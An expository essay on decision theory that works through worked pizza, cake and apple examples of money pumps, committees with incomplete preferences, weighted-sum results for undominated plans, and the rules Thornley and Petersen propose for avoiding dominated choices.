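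A related difficulty arises if the committee never holds Z under the veto rule. In the sweetening tree, the committee starts with A and blocks the swap to B, so it never ends up with B. If the later offer of A+ is certain, both members can give up their vetoes and trade A for B and then B for A+. But if that offer might not come, any contract that lets the committee move to B creates some chance that it gets stuck there, whatever the values of p and q. Whether the risk is worth taking then depends on how much each member stands to gain or lose, not just on how they rank the options.

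#### Effects on later swaps

Changing which pizza the committee holds can also change which later offers it accepts. This doesn't cause trouble in the five-pizza example, because the committee accepts sausage whichever pizza it holds. Adding olives does cause trouble. Both members like olives more than mushroom and less than sausage, but David prefers anchovy to olives and olives to pepperoni, while John prefers pepperoni to olives and olives to anchovy.

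Suppose each of the three offers is now equally likely to be any of the six pizzas, which gives 216 possible sequences. Under the veto rule, 13 of these end with mushroom, 40 with pepperoni, 40 with olives and 31 with anchovy. If John gives up his veto as before, David must give up his with probability 8/11 to keep anchovy at 31. On average over the draw, 7 sequences then end with mushroom, 47 with pepperoni and 39 with olives. The contract makes olives less likely, as well as mushroom, because a committee that has changed from mushroom to anchovy will no longer accept olives.

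That could leave David worse off. Say his utilities are 1 for mushroom, 1.1 for pepperoni and 2.5 for olives. The total change in his utility across the 216 sequences is

7 × 1.1 − 6 × 1 − 1 × 2.5 = −0.8,

so he would refuse. The members may still have a deal available. If John also gives olives a utility of 2.5 and the other utilities are as before, both would gain if David gave up his veto with probability 1/2. But to find that deal, they need to know how much each of them cares about each pizza. Wentworth and Lorell mention the possibility of such side effects, and they expect that the effects will generally be good if the members judge each pizza by its prospects as well as its taste.

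#### Pizzas worth having for later trades

The chance of later trades matters even more if each trader wants a particular pizza in exchange, instead of accepting whatever the members have. John and David might then take a pizza they like less in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. Suppose they hold pepperoni and can swap it for mushroom, and there is a 60% chance that a vegetarian will then offer them sausage for the mushroom. To David, holding mushroom is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for pepperoni. To John, it is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, compared with 3. Both would therefore agree to the swap, even though they would rather eat pepperoni than mushroom.

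Once it is too late for the vegetarian to turn up, mushroom is worth only 1 to David and 2 to John. A fixed ranking of pizzas can't reflect this change, so the contract would have to specify what the members accept at each moment given what they have learned by then. Wentworth and Lorell suggest rewriting the argument this way but don't do it.

They also point out that John and David, in their example, oddly look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the pizza in front of them once offers arrive. This would make sense if someone else, such as a designer, had chosen the committee's preferences beforehand, or if evolution or the training of an AI system had shaped them. *Crystal Healing*, drafted before Wentworth and Lorell published their post, approaches the subject this way, examining how agents with incomplete preferences might become expected utility maximizers and which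 preferences different kinds of training would favour.

#### Whether the contracts come to an end

A committee with many members and options may have many gaps. Wentworth and Lorell don't prove that a series of contracts would close them all, or work out which ranking the committee would end up with. They assume that the members can sign any contract, that for some of the possible contracts no other contract is better for everyone, and that the members reach agreement. Lorell writes in the comments that he finds this step convincing but wishes it were more constructive.

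Another reader objects that the members can follow the recipe for choosing p and q and still miss a gain much of the time. Wentworth answers that he and Lorell wanted only to show that a strongly incomplete agent always has at least one improvement available, so an agent following an undominated strategy can't be strongly incomplete. He says they didn't mean the recipe to produce the best contract.

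### Undominated plans and weighted sums

Older mathematical work starts from the plan that the members finally adopt, so it does not need to settle whether a series of contracts comes to an end. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies how a machine should act on behalf of several people with different goals. A plan, in this paper, is a set of instructions covering every observation the machine might make. The paper assumes that the people can also choose between plans at random. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) specifies that this random choice happens once, before the machine has observed anything, and that the machine then sticks to the chosen plan.

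Under these assumptions, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. For two members, this means that there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that no other plan scores higher on

w₁ × (first member's expected utility) + w₂ × (second member's expected utility).

To see why, plot each plan as a point on a graph, with the first member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The members can reach any point on the straight line between two plans by choosing between them at random, so the reachable points form a polygon without dents or holes. A plan is undominated if the members can't move up without moving left, or right without moving down, so it lies on the upper right edge of the polygon. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that no part of the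 polygon is above the line or to its right. The line slopes downward, or is horizontal or vertical, and its slope gives the weights.

Suppose a committee has three plans, worth (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2) to its two members. Without random choice, none of them dominates another. But the third plan doesn't maximize any weighted sum, because with weights that add up to 1 it always scores 2, and at least one of the other two scores 2.5 or more. If the members can flip a coin between (5, 0) and (0, 5), each expects 2.5. Both then prefer the coin flip to the third plan, so the third plan is dominated and is no longer an exception.

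If the third plan were worth (3, 3), it would be undominated even with coin flips, and it would maximize the weighted sum for any w₁ from 0.4 to 0.6. The committee can therefore choose a compromise over the extreme plans, but it won't keep one that is worse for everyone than a coin flip.

Conversely, a plan that maximizes a weighted sum is undominated if every weight is positive. This can fail if a weight is zero. If the second member has zero weight, for example, (5, 0) scores as high as (5, 1), which dominates it. Critch and Russell state the result in both directions and allow zero weights, which is slightly too strong given their definition of an undominated plan. In Critch's earlier paper, a plan is dominated only if another plan is strictly better for both members, and with that definition the result holds in both directions even with zero weights.

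#### The weights behind the pizza contract

John and David's contract weights David's utility by 2/3 and John's by 1/3. The weighted utilities are 0 for cheese, 4/3 for mushroom, 7/3 each for pepperoni and anchovy, and 4 for sausage. An agent with this utility function would swap mushroom for anchovy, as John has agreed to do. It would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it could either keep David's veto on that swap or drop it. Under the contract, the draw determines which happens.

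With these weights, the contract yields a total of 3.072, and the veto rule yields 3.024. No plan yields more than the contract, because the offers don't depend on what the committee holds, so it can do no better than accept every offer that raises its weighted utility. The contract therefore maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, as the theorem requires, even though Wentworth and Lorell's recipe doesn't use weights.

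The weights don't mean that David matters twice as much as John, because rescaling either member's utilities would change the weights that describe the same contract. Other contracts that benefit both members correspond to other weights, and the members would have to bargain over which contract to choose, which could fail.

#### Harsanyi's theorem

A better-known result by the economist John Harsanyi also involves a weighted sum. He considered a planner who chooses on behalf of a society. He assumed that the individuals and the planner all maximize expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original 1955 proof contained a mistake and that several others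 have since published correct proofs.

We can't use Harsanyi's theorem to show that a committee will become an expected utility maximizer, because the theorem assumes that the group already is one. It establishes only the form of the group's utility function. Critch and Russell don't make this assumption and rely instead on the plan being undominated. When all the members assign the same probabilities to events, their result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

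#### Members with different beliefs

Shared beliefs matter because, without them, a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities is not the expected value of a single utility function under a single set of probabilities. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole cake. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

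If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the colour. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this plan, because Alice's weight would have to be at least 2/3 when the cake is red and at most 1/3 when it is green. Critch and Russell show that an undominated plan must generally shift weight over time towards the members whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

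#### One agreement or many

Even with shared beliefs, the theorem covers only a single choice among plans. The committee may use different weights in its next choice, so a series of undominated choices need not fit one utility function. Other plans may also tie with the committee's plan under that function. With equal weights, (5, 0), (0, 5) and the coin flip between them all score 2.5, so a single maximizer would be indifferent among them, while the committee might insist on the coin flip to be fair.

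But changing the weights can leave every member worse off. Suppose the committee must choose between (3, 0) and (0, 2) on Monday and between (2, 0) and (0, 3) on Tuesday, and that each member's utilities add up over the two days. Neither option dominates the other on either day. If the committee picks (0, 2) on Monday and (2, 0) on Tuesday, each member ends up with 2. The opposite choices would have given each member 3.

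No fixed weights fit the worse pair of choices, because Monday's choice requires the first member's weight to be at most 0.4 and Tuesday's requires it to be at least 0.6. Equal weights fit the better pair. If the members make a single undominated agreement covering both days, the same weights must apply on both. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is therefore most secure when the members can settle everything in advance, although a committee could also avoid the loss without a contract by using a planning rule that compares plans for both days.

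## The case that preferences can stay incomplete without loss

The committee could have avoided its poor result over Monday and Tuesday by comparing whole plans before choosing. The four plans give the two members totals of (5, 0), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 5). Both members prefer (3, 3) to (2, 2), so the committee would have rejected (2, 2), and it could have picked any of the other three without ranking them. A plan that began with (0, 2) on Monday would have required taking (0, 3) on Tuesday. The committee has no preference between Tuesday's two options, so following that plan would not have gone against its preferences.

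Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen argue that agents with incomplete preferences lose out when they judge trades one at a time, and that they can avoid this by comparing plans instead, without completing their preferences.

### A money pump that doesn't force a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the souring tree in 1997 as a money pump against incomplete preferences. The tree permits a loss but doesn't force one. Thornley points out that an agent can rule out the loss by deciding to refuse the second swap if it makes the first. The agent doesn't rank B against A-, so it can keep to this decision without acting against any preference.

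Gustafsson still counts the tree against incomplete preferences, and his argument depends on which of the two swaps was the mistake. He thinks it is irrational to make both, and that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. An agent can only act at particular moments, so a requirement that no single choice ever violates couldn't guide it.

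Gustafsson argues that the first swap must be the mistake. It can't be the second, because by then A is gone and the agent is choosing between B and A-, which it doesn't rank. The lost chance to keep A shouldn't affect that choice. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the agent then stops at B.

The 2019 committee would also refuse the first swap, but Gustafsson's caution differs from the veto rule. In its general form, caution means avoiding an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and couldn't turn out better. In the sweetening tree, refusing the first swap leaves the agent with A, while accepting it leads to B or A+. A+ is better than A, and B is not worse than A, so a cautious agent would accept the first swap, even though the veto rule blocks it.

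Caution helps the agent in both of these trees but hurts it in Gustafsson's longer tree. Suppose an agent has an apple and doesn't rank apples against oranges, even if one of them costs a dollar or two. A trader makes up to four offers, which the agent knows in advance, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

1. The agent keeps the apple and pays $1.
2. The agent keeps the apple and pays $2.
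3. The agent swaps the apple for an orange.
4. The agent swaps the apple for an orange and pays $1.

If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the apple for nothing.

The agent reasons backwards. At the fourth offer, it might keep the apple or pay $1 for the orange, since it doesn't rank these options. If it refuses the third offer, it could end up paying $1 for an orange it could have had free, and it couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the free orange. So a cautious agent accepts the third offer.

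The second offer is then in effect a choice between an apple less $2 and a free orange, and the agent might take either. If it refuses the first offer, it could end up with an apple less $2, which is worse than an apple less $1, and it couldn't end up with anything it prefers to an apple less $1. A cautious agent therefore pays the dollar for an apple it already had.

### Letting refused options count

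The agent pays because it can't rely on what it will do later. Thornley proposes a policy that removes this problem. Under it, the agent never settles on an option if it has already refused one that it strictly prefers.

An agent with this policy won't pay $1 for an orange at the fourth offer after refusing a free one at the third, so it will keep the apple. That makes it safe to refuse the third offer. The agent also won't pay $2 to keep the apple after refusing to pay $1. If it refuses the first offer, it will therefore end up with an apple or an orange and all its money. Neither outcome is worse than an apple less $1, so it has no reason to pay at the first offer.

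Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to choose against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.

Suppose an agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it strictly preferred X to both Y and Z, it would foresee that moving on leads to a worse outcome and take X. So if it moves on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X by its preferences.

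Now suppose the policy requires the agent to choose against a strict preference, say by taking Z when it prefers Y. The policy must then rule out Y because Y is worse than X, and leave only Z. But X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, so X is better than Z by transitivity. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X, and we have just seen that this is impossible.

The same reasoning works with more options. If an agent rules out an option because it has refused something better, it must also rule out everything worse than that option. So no option it may still choose is worse than one it has ruled out.

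Thornley claims that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. This is true of pumps that rely on forcing the agent to pay, and the policy makes the agent unexploitable. But it doesn't make the agent opportunistic, because it depends only on options the agent has already refused, not those it could still reach. In the sweetening tree, the agent has refused nothing before the first swap, so the policy allows it to turn that swap down, keep A and miss A+. The policy also wouldn't stop the owner of the apple from paying $1 at the first offer on a whim.

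#### Is it reasonable to stick to the plan?

By letting refused options count, Thornley's policy rejects Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still available matter.

Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it comes to prefer something else. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to do this. But he doesn't see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan. At the fourth offer, the agent doesn't rank the apple against an orange less $1. Its only reason for planning not to buy the orange was presumably that it could have had one for free, and by then it no longer can.

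A defender of incomplete preferences only has to show that the agent will keep to the plan and knows that it will, not that abandoning the plan would be irrational. Gustafsson himself notes that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who described such an approach in 1995, stressed that it is rational for agents to expect to follow it. An agent that expects this doesn't need to pay a dollar to protect itself from its own later choices.

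Gustafsson holds that the first swap in the souring tree is a mistake even for an agent that is certain it would stop at B, because his argument doesn't depend on what the agent expects. He may have identified a flaw in the agent's rationality, but if the agent is right about itself, the flaw does it no harm, since it ends up with B, which is no worse by its own preferences than anything else it could have had.

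Gustafsson wants to establish what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is meant to predict what very capable agents will do. Thornley argues that such agents have good reason to adopt his policy if they have preference gaps, because it protects them from exploitation and never requires them to change or act against their preferences.

The policy wouldn't help the academic with cyclic preferences, who pays the dean $20 to go away. The academic could keep contract A without paying by refusing every offer, but at the last offer the academic strictly prefers C to A, so refusing it would mean acting against a preference. An agent with preference gaps can avoid its losses by following a plan that never requires this, while an agent with cyclic preferences must override or change them.

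### The Caprice Rule

To avoid missing gains, an agent has to consider what it could still get as well as what it has refused. The Caprice Rule requires both. At the start, the agent compares the results of all its available plans and discards any plan if it strictly prefers the result of another. It then carries out any one of the remaining plans.

The sweetening tree can end in A, B or A+. The agent discards the plan that ends with A because it prefers A+. It doesn't rank B against either of the others, so it may end up with A+ or B. In the souring tree, it discards the plan that ends with A- because it prefers A, and may end up with A or B. In both trees, once it has made the first swap, it has no preference between its remaining options, so it can carry out either plan without acting against its preferences.

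| Rule | Possible results in the sweetening tree | Possible results in the souring tree |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | A | A |
| Thornley's policy | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| Caprice Rule | B or A+ | A or B |

If there are finitely many plans and the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles, at least one plan always survives. We can start from any plan and, as long as the agent prefers the result of another, move to that one. Returning to an earlier plan would complete a cycle, so we must eventually reach a plan that the agent has no reason to discard.

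If the agent knows which offers are coming and carries out its plan, it can't accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. But real agents can reconsider their plans partway through and often face events they can't predict. Petersen's results cover these cases.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley and applies to some agents whose preferences aren't even transitive.

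#### Suzumura consistency

Suppose someone is indifferent between tea and plain coffee and prefers coffee with a biscuit to plain coffee, but has a preference gap between coffee with a biscuit and tea. These preferences violate transitivity, which would close the gap by requiring a preference for coffee with a biscuit over tea.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, and that a weaker condition, named Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is enough. Under this condition, if an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, and the chain leads back to its starting point, none of the preferences in the chain can be strict.

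The tea drinker meets this condition. Someone who prefers coffee to tea but is indifferent between tea and cocoa and between cocoa and coffee does not, because the chain from coffee to tea to cocoa and back to coffee includes a strict preference. Petersen cites a result by Walter Bossert and Suzumura that preferences are consistent in this sense if and only if they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. An agent's preferences can therefore have gaps that could be filled without changing the preferences it already has.

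#### Strong maximality

Maximality, the usual choice rule for incomplete preferences, rules out an option only if the agent strictly prefers another available option. It would let the tea drinker choose either tea or coffee with a biscuit, since neither is worse than anything on offer. But the tea drinker considers tea exactly as good as plain coffee, which is worse than coffee with a biscuit.

Strong maximality, Bradley's rule, goes further. The agent first discards every option it strictly disprefers to another, then any remaining option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. The tea drinker first discards plain coffee and then tea, leaving only coffee with a biscuit.

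Bradley proves that this rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. The inconsistent drinker, for example, discards tea because they prefer coffee, then cocoa because it is as good as tea, and finally coffee because it is as good as cocoa, which leaves no options.

#### The tie-break

The two decision trees contain no ties, so strong maximality only discards dominated options in them. At the start of the souring tree, it discards A- because A is better. But after the agent swaps A for B, A is no longer available, so if the agent applies strong maximality again, it compares only B and A- and discards neither.

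Petersen therefore adds a condition. At each point, the agent first finds the plans that are strongly maximal among those still open to it. From these, it picks one that was not strictly dominated at an earlier point. A- was worse than A at the start, so the agent discards A- and stays with B. The condition applies only when more than one plan is acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against its current preferences.

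An agent that follows the Caprice Rule picks a plan once and carries it out. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality can reconsider at every step without ending up with a dominated plan, because it remembers earlier alternatives.

### Three ways of choosing over time

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should handle a series of choices, so Petersen examines the three main approaches separately.

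A naive agent picks a plan from those still open, takes the first step and then picks again, without predicting whether it will change its mind. In the souring tree, a naive agent that uses ordinary strong maximality might set out for B and then switch to A-, but the tie-break prevents this.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by working backwards from the end. This is difficult when it faces a preference gap, because its preferences don't determine what it will choose. Rabinowicz suggested splitting the problem into cases, one for each option the agent might pick. The agent solves each case and compares the solutions. In the souring tree, if it would pick A- at the second offer, it should keep A. If it would pick B, it could keep A or move to B. Either way, it ends up with A or B.

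A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, even if it later prefers to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced this approach in 1990.

Petersen's first six propositions concern agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences that take the naive or sophisticated approach, or that look only at the present step.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
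|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step at a time, with strong maximality | Nothing depends on chance | Its preferences can't force it into a sure loss |
| 2 | Naively, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Nothing depends on chance | It ends with an undominated result |
| 3 | Naively, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chances don't depend on the agent's later plans | Its judgments of plans stay consistent over time |
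| 4 | Sophisticatedly, with strong maximality | Splitting at ties and gaps | It may still accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain |
| 5 | Sophisticatedly, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Nothing depends on chance; splitting as above | It ends with an undominated result |
| 6 | Sophisticatedly, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chances may depend on the agent's later plans | Its judgments of plans stay consistent over time |

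The first proposition doesn't require foresight. To force an agent into a sure loss, a trader would need a chain of swaps that the agent's preferences lead it through and that ends with something worse than it started with. Suzumura consistency rules out such a chain. This is compatible with Gustafsson's apple example, where the agent pays because it looks ahead and distrusts its later choices. An agent that considered only the current offer would refuse to pay $1 or $2 to keep an apple it already had.

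In the second and third propositions, consistency over time means that if the agent finds a plan acceptable now, it will still find the rest of the plan acceptable as it carries it out. It also means that any continuation the agent later finds acceptable must have been acceptable to it at the start. Without the tie-break, the agent violates the second condition in the souring tree, because it would find A- acceptable after the first swap despite having rejected that option at the start.

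The fourth proposition is the reason sophisticated agents also need the tie-break. An agent may find two options acceptable when it compares them with each other, even though a third option elsewhere in the tree is better than only one of them. A- and B are an example, because A is better than A- but the agent doesn't rank A against B. Splitting handles the souring tree correctly, but backward induction compares options locally, and Petersen proves that this leads to a dominated result in some trees.

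The sixth proposition covers chance events whose probabilities depend on the agent's plans, but the third doesn't. The probability of rain tomorrow doesn't depend on what someone plans to do if it rains. But suppose a predictor decides whether to put money in a transparent box by guessing what the agent will do after seeing inside. The chance that the box is full then depends on what the agent plans to do if it is full. Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus devised a sequential problem of this type.

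Petersen doesn't give a formal proof for resolute agents, because the result follows from how they choose. An agent that picks an undominated plan and always keeps to it can't end up following a dominated one. Gustafsson objects to resolute choice, arguing that it is irrational to act against one's preferences at the time of acting. That objection applies when a resolute agent has cyclic preferences, but not when it keeps to a plan across a preference gap, as in the two trees.

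Petersen assumes throughout that the agent has a definite probability for every event, so gaps in its preferences come from what it wants, not from how likely it thinks things are. The proofs therefore don't cover Bewley's borrower, whose gaps come from uncertainty about the chance of a bad outcome. Some of the proofs also assume that the agent's preferences don't change as it moves through the decision tree.

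The agent must also be aware of the possible offers, though it needn't know which will come. Suppose an agent in the sweetening tree has never considered that someone might offer it A+ after the first swap. It sees only a choice between A and B, so it may keep A and later regret it. Petersen notes that completing its preferences wouldn't prevent this. An agent indifferent between A and B could make the same choice and have the same regret.

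### What committee members have to give up

A committee can use a planning rule if its members vote on whole plans and give up the right to veto single steps. In the sweetening tree, they would compare A with A+ before the first swap, see that A+ is better for both, and discard the plan of staying with A. Neither member would have to accept a fixed exchange rate between their utilities.

But the members may not want to pick freely among the undominated plans. The Caprice Rule allows the committee to end up with B in both trees. The first member's utility would then fall from 3 to 1, a loss that the veto rule would have prevented.

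The committee can keep this protection by adopting a stricter rule. Its members consider only plans that leave each of them at least as well off as refusing every offer, and they pick an undominated plan from among these. They end up with A+ in the sweetening tree and keep A in the souring tree. Such a plan always exists when there are finitely many plans, because refusing every offer is a candidate. The chosen plan is also undominated among all plans, because any plan that dominated it would leave every member at least as well off as refusing every offer, and so would be a candidate too.

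This version keeps the veto but applies it to plans instead of steps. It repairs the fault in the 2019 committee without giving the committee a preference between A and B. Wentworth and Lorell's contract also requires members to give up vetoes, but it changes which swaps the committee accepts from then on. A vote on plans settles only the current series of offers, and the members still disagree about A+ and B afterwards.

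A committee may find it harder than a single agent to carry out its plan. A single agent with a gap between B and A+ has no objection to moving from B to A+. But the committee's second member gets a utility of 5 from B and only 2 from A+, so would rather break the agreement once the committee holds B. If the first member expects this, they will veto the first swap, and the committee will stay with A.

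The members therefore need a way to hold one another to the plan. Gustafsson makes the related point that an agent's ability to bind itself in advance is an additional option, which belongs in the decision tree and may have drawbacks. Moving from A to A+ gains each member one point. If making the agreement binding takes more than one point from either member, that member will prefer to keep A, and the committee will be right to forgo the gain.

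## Which choices are dominated when future offers are uncertain

A planning rule discards a plan if another plan leads to something the agent prefers, so the agent needs to know where its plans lead. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth identifies this requirement as the problem with the Caprice Rule. An agent may think ahead and still not know which trades it will get to make. When someone offers John and David an anchovy pizza for their mushroom one, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. Wentworth also thinks small decision trees are a poor model of real environments, though he accepts that adding chance events could in principle deal with unknown offers.

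Thornley replies that the rule extends easily to uncertain offers. The agent predicts how it would respond to each possible later offer, and uses this to work out how likely each of its present options is to lead to each final result. Each option is then a lottery over final results, and the agent discards one only if it prefers another available lottery. If it doesn't know that some lottery is available, it may miss out, but it then has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed.

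To apply this reply, we have to know which lotteries an agent with preference gaps prefers, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The sweetening tree with an uncertain offer

Suppose the committee in the sweetening tree knows that if it swaps A for B, there is only a 50% chance that someone will then offer A+. It can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Result if the A+ offer comes | Result if it doesn't | Expected scores |
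|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A (3, 1) | A (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Swap to B and stay there | B (1, 5) | B (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Swap to B and take A+ if possible | A+ (4, 2) | B (1, 5) | (2.5, 3.5) |

Compared with keeping A, the third plan lowers the first member's expected score by half a point and raises the second member's by two and a half. The committee therefore has a gap between the two plans, so it can keep A under a planning rule that compares expected scores. Under the same rule, it could not keep A when the offer was certain.

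If the offer comes with probability r, the third plan's expected scores are (1 + 3r, 5 − 3r). Compared with keeping A, the second member always gains from this plan, and the first member doesn't lose if r is at least 2/3. Keeping A is therefore dominated when r is at least 2/3.

One reader in the thread thinks keeping A is a mistake even at 50%. If the offer comes, the third plan yields A+, which the committee prefers to A. If it doesn't, the plan yields B, which the committee doesn't rank below A. Keeping A can therefore turn out worse than the third plan but not better.

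### Statewise dominance and pseudodominance

Thornley separates two standards that are easy to confuse here. A state is one complete way for the chance events to turn out.

- One lottery statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and strictly better in at least one.
- One lottery statewise pseudodominates another if its outcome isn't strictly worse in any state and is strictly better in at least one.

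Dominance requires the committee to rank the plans' outcomes against each other in every state, but pseudodominance allows gaps in some states. The third plan pseudodominates keeping A but doesn't dominate it, because the committee doesn't rank B against A.

Thornley thinks that capable agents would plausibly avoid statewise dominated lotteries. An agent that picks one passes up an option that is at least as good in every respect it cares about, whatever happens. A committee of expected utility maximizers always avoids such lotteries if its members agree on the probabilities and the better outcome has some chance of occurring. This is because an option that is no worse for any member in any state cannot give any member a lower expected utility.

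The reader argues that agents should also avoid pseudodominated lotteries, because they could regret choosing them. Someone who kept A and then learned that A+ would have been available would wish they had swapped, even if they couldn't compare A with B.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give some support for this view. In one of their examples, the first option yields A+ in both of two states, while the second yields A in one and B in the other. Ordinary dominance doesn't settle the choice, because the agent doesn't rank A+ against B, but they think the agent clearly has to take the first option. They explain this with a principle they call Strong Competitiveness, which requires an agent to choose a competitive action whenever one is available. An action is competitive if its result in every state is no worse than any alternative's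 result in that state. In the sweetening tree, this principle would forbid keeping A.

The example is less convincing if we give the outcomes the committee's scores and make the two states equally likely. The first option is then worth (4, 2) and the second (2, 3), so the second member has a good reason to object to the first option. Bales and colleagues don't defend Strong Competitiveness at length. They base their main argument on a weaker principle, which says only that competitive actions are permissible.

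Thornley's example against pseudodominance is a choice between careers. Suppose someone has no preference between being an accountant and being a musician, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't change that. They can become an accountant, or choose a path that will almost certainly make them a musician but has a small chance of making them an accountant with the extra dollar. The second option pseudodominates the first, but it seems reasonable to have no preference between them. The reader answers that anyone with limited precision will have small gaps like this in their preferences, and would do better by their own standards without them. Thornley replies that some agents may have gaps that no correct answer would fill.

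Under the reader's standard, even a tiny chance of a later offer can determine which option the committee must choose. If swapping A for B carried a one-in-a-million chance of an A+ offer, the committee would have to swap, even though the first member's expected score would be 1.000003 instead of 3. If keeping A instead carried the same chance of a later offer of B+, a slightly improved B, and swapping led only to B, the committee would have to keep A.

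### A cycle from pseudodominance

Thornley also objects that an agent that always preferred the pseudodominating lottery would have cyclic preferences. Let A- have scores (2, 0) as before, B+ have (2, 6), and B- have (0, 4). Each of the two states below has probability one half.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | B | (1, 5) |
| Second | B- | A+ | (2, 3) |
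| Third | A | A | (3, 1) |
| Fourth | A- | B+ | (2, 3) |

The first lottery pseudodominates the second, because B is better than B- in state 1 and the agent doesn't rank B against A+ in state 2. The second pseudodominates the third, because the agent doesn't rank B- against A and prefers A+ to A. The third pseudodominates the fourth in the same way that the first pseudodominates the second. The fourth pseudodominates the first, because the agent doesn't rank A- against B and prefers B+ to B.

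The table uses the same two states for all four comparisons, so Thornley doesn't need to switch states between comparisons to produce the cycle, as the reader suspected he had. A trader offering these lotteries before anyone knew the state could lead the agent from B around the cycle and back to B, charging a small fee for each swap. A rule meant to prevent losses would therefore give the agent exploitable preferences like those of the academic who paid the dean.

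A committee of expected utility maximizers avoids the cycle. It is indifferent between the second and fourth lotteries. It has a preferential gap between each of those and both the first and third lotteries, and also between A and B.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) constructs a similar cycle from three gambles over three equally likely states. The first yields A+, B and A in the three states, the second yields A, A+ and B, and the third yields B, A and A+. Each pseudodominates the next, and the third pseudodominates the first. Yet all three give the agent a one-third chance each of A+, A and B, so it would be paying only to change which prize it gets in which state.

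### Picking at random

There is a better argument against an agent that chooses at random. Suppose the committee has a 50% chance of being offered A+ and flips a fair coin to decide between keeping A and swapping to B for good. A planning rule that compares expected scores allows either plan. The coin flip leads to A or B with equal probability, for expected scores of (2, 3). Swapping to B and then taking A+ if it is offered leads to A+ or B with equal probability, for expected scores of (2.5, 3.5). Both members prefer this, so the coin flip is dominated, although neither keeping A nor swapping to B for good is dominated on its own.

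The reader proposed selling the agent a commitment that would make A+ more likely and A less likely while leaving the chance of B unchanged, as in John and David's contract. The reader later gave up this money pump after concluding that an agent following the Caprice Rule never keeps A. But Thornley's version of the rule permits the agent to keep A if it has no preference between A and the lottery it would get by swapping, and the committee has no preference between the two.

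An agent can avoid the problem by including random choices among the plans it compares. It would then discard the coin flip between A and B, but it could still keep A for certain, or flip a coin between keeping A and the third plan. The problem also arises for agents that pick on a whim, though they might not think of themselves as choosing a lottery. If a designer built a thousand such agents and about half kept A while the others stayed with B, the designer could have had about 500 with A+ and 500 with B instead.

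Settling the choice between A and B in advance doesn't always help, however. Thornley imagines a designer whose agent will consider only the current offer. Two series of offers are equally likely. In one, choosing A means missing A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses a gain with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first series had a probability of 0.6, always choosing B would reduce this to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to build an agent that looks ahead.

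### Opaque sweetening

In the cases so far, one lottery had a strictly better outcome in at least one state. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asked whether an agent should ever prefer a lottery that doesn't have a better outcome in any state. His puzzle is now known as opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will contain A and which will contain B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box, turning A into A+ or B into B+. You may take either box, and you have a gap between A and B that remains if a dollar is added to either.

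| Choice | A is in the left box | A is in the right box | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A (3, 1) | B (1, 5) | (2, 3) |
| Right box | B+ (2, 6) | A+ (4, 2) | (3, 4) |

Bales and colleagues argue that you are not rationally required to take the right box. Whichever way the coin landed, you have no preference between the contents of the boxes, so the left box is competitive and you may take it. Hare considered the similar argument that you may defer to your better-informed self, who would be willing to take either box after seeing inside.

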